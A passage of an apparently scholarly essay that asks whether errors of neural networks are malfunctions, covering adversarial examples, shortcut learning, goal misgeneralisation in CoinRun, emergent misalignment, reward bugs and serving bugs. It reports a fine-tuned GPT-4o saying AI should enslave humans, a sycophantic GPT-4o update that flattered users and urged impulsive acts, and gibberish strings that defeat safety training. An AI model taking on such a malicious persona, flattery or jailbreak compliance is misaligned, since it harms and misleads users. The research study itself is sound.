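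Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his own images. The new network got only 2.5% of ordinary photographs right, and on 75.9% it gave the label that the rule would have assigned, which is what a person would have learned from those images. When he used the standard method, the new network got 23.7% right, so he did reproduce the original effect, but it was weaker than the published 43.7%.

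Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns to learn. Every image is all black or all white, apart from random noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But when he trained a large network until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel could alter its answer on almost any test image. The same network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data.

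Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues at MIT accepted these results in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They claim only that fixing the bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples, because networks would still use fragile features that predict the label. They say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs.

In this debate, "bug" means a quirk of one network that does not reflect the data, and such a quirk need not be a malfunction. The network trained on black and white images became fragile by fitting wrong labels. Fitting them lowered the loss on the training images, so the components that fit them did what training rewarded, and the fragility is a side effect.

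Nakkiran also objects that the 2019 definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous because every dataset has features that meet it. This is a problem for the definition, but the experiment does not depend on it, since the accuracies on ordinary photographs would need explaining whatever the patterns were called.

### Patterns made by the processing

Buckner asks whether these patterns are real properties of pandas and gibbons. He thinks the debate has relied too much on a choice between signal and noise, and he proposes a third category, the artefact. An artefact helps with prediction, as a signal does, but it arises partly from how the input is processed.

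A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light came from, although there were no bright discs in the scene. Similarly, in the Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing, a sum of smooth waves used to approximate a sudden jump overshoots near the jump. The overshoot accurately shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. Buckner's own example is a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine. The jagged shapes he saw were a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, but they were not a feature of the forest.

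Buckner does not conclude that non-robust features are artefacts. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that people miss, so a pattern can be real even if people cannot detect it. Whether something is an artefact also depends on the investigator's purpose. For example, the director J. J. Abrams wanted the lens flares in his *Star Trek* film, so they were not artefacts there.

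One test Buckner proposes is to apply many different learning methods to the same data, since a pattern that turns up in all of them is less likely to be an artefact. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports something close to this test. Non-robust features taken from networks trained on labelled images were largely useless to networks trained by self-supervised methods, which learn without labels. The paper calls these features shortcuts specific to one way of training.

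This counts against the idea that non-robust features are natural properties that people fail to see. It matters less for whether a component is functioning. On a selected-effect theory, producing an artefact can be a component's function. Buckner's visual cortex did not evolve to produce migraines, so the jagged shapes are a malfunction even though they predict the forest. If training had kept a component because a similar distortion predicted the right label, producing the distortion would be part of that component's function.

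### Interference between features

Later work offers a cause inside the network. Networks often represent more features than they have units to hold them, which researchers call superposition. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and when there are too many features for every direction to be at right angles to the others, the features overlap. The network's reading of one feature is then

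reading = the feature's own activation + sum of (activation of each other feature × its overlap with this one)

Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each. An ordinary image might fully activate three of them, adding 0.3 to the feature's reading, and the network can learn to ignore readings that small. An attacker who activates all 100 by only 0.1 each adds 1.0, as much as the feature itself would add if fully present.

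Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition explains adversarial vulnerability in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced both the superposition and the vulnerability. They could not measure superposition directly in a full-sized image classifier, so they used an indirect measure, how accurately a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the activations. The results were consistent with those from the small networks.

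Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack on small networks from the arrangement of their features. Attacks found by the standard method matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. As the feature arrangements of separately trained networks became more similar, the share of attacks that worked on both rose from 5% to 98%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but is not the only possible cause.

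Superposition suggests another interpretation of the 2019 experiment. Gorton and Lewis propose that an adversarial image activates an interfering combination of circuits that are each useful, and that a network trained on such images learns those circuits. If so, the panda picture need not contain a gibbon pattern. The value for "gibbon" may rise because interference from many other features adds to it.

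The same conditions exist in language models. Llama 3 8B, for example, scores more than 128,000 possible tokens from 4,096 numbers, so overlap is unavoidable. But Stevinson and colleagues ran their experiments on synthetic tasks and image classifiers, so applying their findings to language models is an inference.

Changes to text are visible, and adversarial text often looks like gibberish. Adding an unreadable string to a request can lead a language model to produce material that its developers trained it to refuse. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can use information in such text. They garbled short passages about invented subjects and asked models ungarbled questions about the passages. Five models not used to create the garbled text answered 80% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 98%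 for the original passages and 54% for passages with shuffled words and added symbols. On simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 54%, 88% and 27%, in the same order.

Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on 1,000 garbled instructions paired with normal answers. These models won 49.7% of head-to-head comparisons with models fine-tuned on readable versions of the instructions.

This resembles the 2019 result, since material that looks meaningless to people can teach a network something that works on ordinary inputs. But the garbled passages retain some meaning. One about a rising share price still contains "stock", "price" and "20%" among scraps of code and German, and Duan and colleagues found that models filter out the irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest. The experiments show that components can respond usefully to text that people find unreadable, but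 not that strings which defeat safety training work for the same reason.

### Adversarial inputs and the four standards

A component might respond to a faint pattern common in photographs of gibbons and raise the score for "gibbon" when that pattern appears in the altered panda picture.

A component that pushed the network toward "gibbon" on the panda picture failed by the objective as computed, because it raised the loss. If the network gives "gibbon" 99.3%, at most 0.7% is left for "panda", so the loss on this picture is at least 4.96.

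If a component's function is the effect that led training to keep it, whether the component malfunctions here depends on how one describes that effect, as with the frog and the pellet. It succeeds if training kept it for responding to the pattern, but gives a false alarm if training kept it for signalling gibbons.

The developer wanted a program that names the animal in a picture, so the component fails to do what the developer intended. A developer can sometimes excuse this by saying that the program is meant only for untampered photographs. But Buckner describes stickers that make a recognition system mistake a stop sign for a yield sign, and a company selling software for cars has to expect stickers on signs.

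Judged by the task the network is being used for, the component fails for a user who wants to identify the animal but succeeds for the attacker. In another of Buckner's cases, a man wore glasses with a specially printed pattern, and a face-recognition network classified him as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. If he wanted to pass for her, the network's components worked well for his purpose.

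### Whether the component is broken

Nakkiran's images offer some support for calling this a malfunction. One network misclassifies such an image while others of the same design classify it correctly, so the image seems to be a fair test and the fault seems to lie in the weights. His black and white images make the case stronger. Even before alteration, these images contained random noise ten times as large as the change that fools the finished network. The network was also robust after one pass through the data, so it lost an ability it once had, like a heart that fails in old age.

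The argument that the component is not malfunctioning starts from Millikan's Normal conditions. In training, the component's response helped because the faint pattern usually came with a gibbon. An attacker adds the pattern without the gibbon. On the superposition account, the relevant condition is that only a few features are active at once, and Stevinson and colleagues note that an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produce. Conditions can be abnormal for the component even when people cannot see the change. Similarly, a diver whose tank somebody has filled with pure nitrogen will pass out, although the gas looks like air and his lungs are healthy.

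A theorist who follows Neander can also deny that the component fails at all. On this view, its function is to respond to the pattern, and the pattern is present and the component responds to it. The 2019 experiment supports this by showing that such patterns predict the right label on ordinary photographs. The mistake then belongs to the whole network, which gives the pattern too much weight, or to developers who chose an objective that rewards any pattern that predicts the label.

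These arguments differ mainly over whether an altered input falls within normal conditions when its feature was present in training. If normal conditions require only that the pattern occurs, the altered panda picture meets them and the component works. If they also require a gibbon to be present, the picture does not meet them, and the component is sound but its input is misleading. The component is not broken in either case. To call this a malfunction, one has to hold both that the component's function is to signal gibbons and that any picture that looks ordinary to a person is a suitable test. The second claim is hard to defend because training never compared images by how they look to people.

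When adversarial images transfer between networks and can teach a new network something, the component is probably not malfunctioning. Nakkiran's images are harder to judge because they contain no feature that training rewarded, so the argument from proper functioning does not apply. The case for malfunction is stronger for these images, but incomplete. The black and white training images included random noise, but almost never noise that happened to target the network's weak points. Training rewarded the early network for telling black from white on these images, and its resistance to targeted noise may have been a by-product that training did nothing to preserve.

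Adversarial training can change whether such an error counts as a malfunction. For each image, the program finds the alteration that most raises the loss, within a set limit, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Altered images are then among the conditions in which training shaped the components. If a component loses its resistance to them while that resistance would still lower the training loss, and a similar alteration then fools the finished network, the component is malfunctioning. The same error in a network trained without altered images would not show that any part was malfunctioning.

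## Shortcuts and misgeneralising circuits

Networks also give wrong answers to ordinary, unaltered inputs. Often this is because a component relies on a feature that accompanied the right answer in training but does not in the new input.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that scores well on the usual tests but fails when conditions change. The usual tests draw examples at random from the same collection as the training data. If nearly every cow in that collection stands on grass, a rule that identifies cows by the grass will score well. To expose the shortcut, researchers need data that differ systematically from the training data, such as photographs of cows on beaches. Overfitting is easier to catch, because an overfitted network fails on new examples from the same collection.

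Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could guess fairly well from that hospital's rate of pneumonia. Animals also take shortcuts. Some rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they appeared to be telling apart colours that rats can barely see. The rats' sense of smell was working normally, and the experimenters had misunderstood what the rats were doing.

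### A unit that responds to grass

Suppose a network is trained to tell cows from camels on 500 images of each, with 475 of the cows on grass and 475 of the camels on sand. One unit responds to grass and raises the score for "cow", and without grass the network favours "camel". This rule is right for 95% of the images. Another unit responds to the animal's shape and is right for 90%, perhaps because some animals are partly hidden.

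If the network could use only one unit, and gave its answers the confidence that the unit's accuracy justified, the average loss would be

grass unit: −(0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20

shape unit: −(0.90 × ln 0.90 + 0.10 × ln 0.10) ≈ 0.33

Training therefore favours the grass unit. A real network can use both units, and if their errors are independent, the loss is lowest when each is weighted in proportion to the logarithm of its odds of being right. The weights are ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or 2.94, for grass and ln(0.90 ÷ 0.10), or 2.20, for shape. Using both lowers the loss to about 0.12, so training keeps the shape unit as well, but the network follows the grass unit whenever the two disagree.

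Now suppose researchers test the network on 1,000 new images in which the background is independent of the animal, with 250 images of each combination.

| | Right answers on the training images | Right answers on the new images |
|---|---|---|
| Grass unit alone | 95% | 50% |
| Shape unit alone | 90% | 90% |
| Both together | 95% | 50% |

The network does no better than guessing on the new images, even though one of its units gets 90% of them right. When shown a cow on a beach, the network gives "camel" a probability of about 68%.

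The grass unit responds to grass in the new images just as it did in training, where this response lowered the loss. A theorist who follows Neander will say that it works perfectly. One who follows Millikan can say that its signal means "cow", because raising the score for "cow" lowered the loss only when the animal was a cow. The signal is then false for the 250 camels on grass, but the unit is not broken, because its success depends on grass and cows going together, and in the new images they do not. The unit also gave wrong answers on 50 of the training images, and training still strengthened it.

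We can still say that the unit fails at something. The developers wanted a network that recognises animals, and the unit falls short of that even on the training images, where it gives right answers for the wrong reason. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations. The unit also fails anyone who wants to sort the new photographs. On either theorist's description, it would fail at the function that training gave it only if it did something like stop responding to the grass in an ordinary photograph of a cow in a meadow.

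Ablating the grass unit would raise accuracy on the new images from 50% to 90% and lower it on images like the training ones from 95% to 90%. An engineer might well remove the unit as unsuitable rather than faulty. If the developers continued training on the evenly mixed images, the best weight for grass would fall to ln(0.5 ÷ 0.5), which is zero. The unit would then lose its function, as the ostrich's wing lost the function of flight.

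### An agent that runs past the coin

The same thing can happen to a network that acts in an environment. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. The network trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

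When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the trained network generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided the enemies and obstacles.

Counting coins can hide this misgeneralisation, because an agent that runs to the end of the level often hits the coin on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an experiment in which an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small advantage may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

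Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They make the difference precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. On one, the agent was heading for a goal, and on the other it was a "device" that reacts in fixed ways to whatever is in front of it. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if

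its reward in the new environment is low, and

probability of its path if it had some goal > probability of its path if it were a device

In a test of this definition on artificial paths in a small grid, a path to where the goal used to be was about eight million times as probable under the goal explanation as under the device explanation. A path that mostly wandered at random was more probable under the device explanation.

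Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define goal misgeneralisation in a way that also covers networks trained without rewards. A model is capable of a task if developers could quickly tune it to do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, it can be interpreted as a good way of achieving that goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the model is capable of achieving the intended goal in a new setting, but its behaviour there is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. The definition does not require the model to represent the goal internally or want anything. Shah and colleagues regard their definition of capability as provisional.

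The main example in "Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals" is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order replaced the expert, the agent followed the bot and collected one penalty after another. When its view was turned upside down instead, it got stuck. Only the first failure is goal misgeneralisation. It also differs from reward hacking, where a model scores well on a badly chosen reward. Here the reward was correct throughout training, and the agent scored badly on it when it followed the bot.

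The difference matters for repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model to predict the results of its actions and another to evaluate those results. Improving the predictions would help an incompetent agent, but it could make matters worse if the evaluations are biased, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

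### What the training record leaves open

In the CoinRun training levels, an agent that aimed for the coin and an agent that simply ran right would have earned the same rewards. According to Shah and colleagues, which agent training produces depends on how the learning system is built and on chance, including the random starting weights.

As with the frog, the history of selection doesn't determine whether the agent's function is to get the coin or to run right. The agent got coins by running right, so both help to explain why its habit survived. If the function is to get the coin, the agent fails when it runs past one, because the coin is no longer where it was in training. If the function is to run right, the agent succeeds. On either view, none of its parts is broken.

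Examining the network narrows the options. The CoinRun network has one output that chooses moves, called the actor, and another that estimates how much reward is still to come, called the critic, which guides the actor during training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept the agent running through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. These two parts of one network had learned to respond to different things from the same levels and reward, so a verdict about the agent does not automatically apply to its parts.

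Under a further test, from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intended an outcome only if it would adapt its behaviour when that outcome was guaranteed. The standard CoinRun agent does not adapt when it already has the coin or is certain to get it, so on this definition it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places does adapt. The test identifies the agent's current aim, but it does not show which effect of the habit led training to keep it.

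Sometimes neither of the obvious descriptions of what training selected for is right. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests a preference for colour over shape. According to *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents' choices in this test correlate with their choices between a green line and a red one. The apparent preference comes from whichever colour channel of the image an agent happened to use to detect its goal.

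A network may also represent the intended goal without pursuing it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines an agent trained to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. In new mazes the agent often heads for the corner and ignores the cheese, but several of its channels still track where the cheese is. Like the shape unit in the cow example, these channels may be working well while other parts outweigh them.

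Developers can change the training record by changing the data. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Running right no longer always earned the reward, so the record no longer fitted both the goal of running right and the goal of reaching the coin. If the component that steers such an agent towards coins later stopped doing so in a similar level, the case for calling it broken would be much firmer.

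An agent may still fail to learn rare exceptions. Suppose it earns 10 in the 98% of levels where the coin is at the end and nothing in the rest. Learning to find the other coins would raise its average reward only from 9.8 to 10. That was evidently enough in CoinRun, but the gain might be too small if such levels were rarer. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimises the worst expected regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got. The regret in the failed levels is the full 10, so this objective penalises the failure even though those levels are rare. The paper shows that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward but not under the regret objective, although current methods don't always find an agent that satisfies it.

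### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should enslave humans, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports it in roughly 20% of GPT-4o's responses and about 50% of those from the newer GPT-4.1.

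*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that emergent misalignment did not arise when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material. The second result shows that writing insecure code was not enough to cause the effect.

One explanation is that the model learned what kind of character writes such code. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* argues that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pre-training because predicting text requires it, and that later training mainly refines one of them, the helpful assistant. An assistant that slips security holes into people's programs looks like a malicious character, and malicious characters do other bad things. Anthropic is confident that this account explains an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it is complete.

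As an illustration, suppose that training changes the odds between two characters, a malicious assistant and a helpful one, and that the odds start at 1 to 99 that the assistant is malicious. The malicious assistant would give an insecure answer 60% of the time and the helpful one would do so 2% of the time, so each insecure answer multiplies the odds by 30. After one answer the probability of a malicious assistant is about 23%, and after two it is about 90%. If the user asks for insecure code for a security course, the helpful assistant is as likely to provide it as the malicious one, so the odds stay the same. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the example shows why the same code could have different effects depending on what the user asked for.

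As in CoinRun, more than one solution fits the training data. A model fine-tuned on insecure code could learn the narrow solution, "write insecure code", or the general one, "be a malicious assistant", and the two differ only on other questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, which found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules and found none that fitted the narrow data equally well with meaningfully less general misalignment.

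However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 openly available models. The models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. Measured rates of misalignment also depend on the test questions, the model that judges the answers and its thresholds. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

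### The features behind it

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They reproduced the effect by training on insecure code, and got a stronger one by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. From the 1,000 features whose activity had grown notably, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

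The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. It also grew more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model did not yet misbehave in any of the standard tests. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm.

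Attention heads are involved too. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far each head's altered output moved the original model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's.

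| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads' original output | With random heads' original output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine questions, each asked 16 times, but the selected heads beat all ten random sets in every copy. Moving the three shared heads' output from one copy to another reproduced, on average, between 59% and 119% of their effect on which prepared answers the model favoured. The heads therefore function similarly in the three copies, as well as occupying the same positions.

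### Fine-tuning or pre-training

Whether these features are working properly depends partly on which stage of training gave them their function. Wang and colleagues think that the features formed in pre-training and that fine-tuning amplified them because they made the bad answers more probable, which lowered the loss.

Later experiments support this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small group of directions in a model's activations before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers to different questions were after fine-tuning. The rest depended partly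 on the fine-tuning data.

If the toxic-persona feature got its function in pre-training, that function is to help predict what nasty characters say in novels, scripts and forum posts. When a fine-tuned model activates it in reply to an ordinary user, the text contains no such character. As far as anyone can tell, the feature itself works properly, and something else activates it at the wrong time. Deleting it might also make the model worse at writing convincing villains.

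If fine-tuning gave the feature a function, that function may be to make insecure code or bad advice more probable, which it does well. Its effect on answers to other questions may then be a side effect, like the noise a heart makes as it pumps. Alternatively, the function may be the broader one of making the assistant malicious, in which case malicious answers about enslaving humans also fulfil it. The fine-tuning data fit both descriptions, and the feature is not malfunctioning under either.

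The two answers are compatible if we distinguish the feature from whatever activates it. Pre-training explains why the model can represent a malicious character, and fine-tuning explains why the assistant now speaks as one. The weight changes made during fine-tuning can get their function only from fine-tuning, because they did not exist before it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) suggests that these changes matter more than any particular feature. Discouraging a model from strengthening a fixed set of features cut emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment returned under prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers. Fine-tuning therefore favoured an effect that more than one part could produce.

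Some evidence also counts against a simple explanation based on characters learned in pre-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models whose pre-training data differed in how they discussed AI. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one trained on the most examples of well-behaved AI. This doesn't rule out the persona account, since novels and forums contain plenty of malicious humans. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on relevant human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on the same content did. The form of the training examples therefore matters as well as the characters in them.

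*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a rival account that leaves more room for malfunction. It argues that fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training, so old behaviour returns. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* points out that erosion and the amplification of a persona would look the same in the model's behaviour but move its activations in different directions. Both may occur. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened features for deception and manipulation and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity.

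Suppose safety training strengthened a component because it steered answers away from harm, and a few hundred steps of narrow fine-tuning then disabled it. A theorist who counts safety training as part of the relevant history can say the component is broken, as a vet would say of the canary's wing. One who looks only at the latest stage would say it has lost its function, because steering away from harm no longer lowered the loss during fine-tuning and probably raised it. Griffiths's test for the ostrich is whether a useless part has had time to begin dwindling, which is hard to translate into training steps.

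A fast recovery alone is weak evidence that the component was merely outweighed and not disabled. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and after 35 small steps only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which suggests that its earlier abilities had survived. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found in its own experiments that an almost immediate recovery was largely an artefact of differences in the length of the training answers.

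## Bugs in training and bugs in serving

In the cow and CoinRun examples, the training program worked as written, but more than one solution fitted the data. Developers also make plainer mistakes, such as writing a reward that favours the wrong answers or running a good model on faulty software. Either way, users get bad answers, and an investigator may search the network for a broken part when there isn't one.

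### A faulty selector and a faulty part

The selector in training is whatever determines which behaviour training strengthens. It includes the reward or loss, the code that computes it, and the people whose judgements affect it. A selector can be faulty even when every part it shapes does well by the selector's own standard.

The same thing can happen when animals learn from rewards. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) uses Millikan's theory that a behaviour learned through reward has the function of obtaining that reward, however bizarre the behaviour is. The brain mechanisms behind learning have a different function, because evolution kept them for producing behaviours that were useful to the animal's ancestors.

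Suppose a dog learns to beg for chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs. The begging performs its function whenever it gets the dog chocolate. The learning mechanism is failing at its function, but only because the dog lives among people who hand out chocolate. If a brain injury made a dog seek out painful things, its learning mechanism would be broken, but the habits the dog learned would still get it what it sought.

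### A reward with the wrong sign

Something like the brain injury happened to Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They were training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Hired workers picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. The instructions told workers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. To keep the writing natural, the training program also penalised the model for moving away from its original probabilities. With both in place, the ideal result for each continuation is

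new probability, proportional to original probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

A code cleanup then introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues say that this would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because a fully reversed objective would reward the model for departing from natural language. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the two reversals cancelled for that term. The penalty therefore still held the model to natural language while the reward pushed it towards whatever people had rated worst.

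Suppose a happy continuation has an original probability of 30% and a reward of 1, a plain one has a probability of 69% and a reward of 0, and an explicit one has a probability of 1% and a reward of −3. If β is 0.5, the correct sign raises the happy continuation to 76% and lowers the explicit one to nearly zero. The reversed sign raises the explicit one to about 85%. Gibberish stays rare because its original probability is close to zero.

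The real model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The team was asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any worker rating the text stop the training. Correcting the sign error fixes the code but not the weights that the faulty run has already produced.

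The reward code malfunctioned here. It had computed the right sign before the change, so it failed to match its past performance as well as its authors' intentions. The components that produced explicit text did what the reward favoured.

### Rewards that worked as written

The same project also went wrong without a bug. When the team trained models to summarise, they told the workers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying. The model trained on the most ratings copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time with news articles. Workers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the workers were not evaluating the quality the team wanted. On the Reddit task, two of the researchers chose the same best summary out of four 61% of the time, while a researcher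 and a worker agreed 38% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%.

A larger example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals, each with its own weight, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

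This can happen even when no signal is broken. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.63. Once that weight passes 25%, the flattering answer scores higher, and at 30% it leads by 0.69 to 0.65.

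The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. Two days after the rollout finished, the sycophancy was clear. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and then restored the previous version of the model.

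On this account, nothing malfunctioned as the reversed sign did. Each signal measured what OpenAI built it to measure, but the company weighted the signals wrongly. The expert testers also did their job, and the company overruled them. However, this explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, and outsiders cannot check it by rerunning the training without the thumbs signal.

OpenAI published another such post-mortem, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), after its models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. It reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which makes these mentions about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere. An audit then compared answers to the same problems. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher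 scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

The audit does not establish that the reward favoured the words themselves. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Researchers could test whether the word itself raised the scores by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in high-scoring answers and scoring them again.

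The habit also grew in answers without the Nerdy instructions. That reward did not apply there, so the growth looks like a side effect. But OpenAI found many examples containing the words in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Writing "goblin" lowers the loss on those examples, so by then training favoured the habit directly. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit.

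### A sound model on faulty software

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the software that runs its Claude models, which gave some users worse answers in August and early September 2025. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another bug gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai characters might appear in the middle of an English answer.

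The remaining bug affected how the software chose each token. The software normally picks at random from the most likely tokens, but a fast method for finding them sometimes returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most likely token. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" the model correctly gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, "the" 0.05, "located" 0.03 and "Lyon" 0.02. If the software drops "Paris" and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1, "Lyon" has a 20% chance of being chosen.

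Anthropic took weeks to trace the bugs. Its tests did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The token-choosing bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running. An earlier workaround had also hidden it until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. They eventually corrected the routing, reversed the faulty server setting and switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens.

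None of these fixes involved retraining. Hoehndorf and colleagues argue that if a heart can no longer pump while everything else stays the same, its structure must have changed. Similarly, if a model's answers get worse while its weights stay the same, something outside the weights must have changed. Engineers can check by running the same computation on different hardware. Anthropic's example of the faulty token search gave correct results on ordinary processors.

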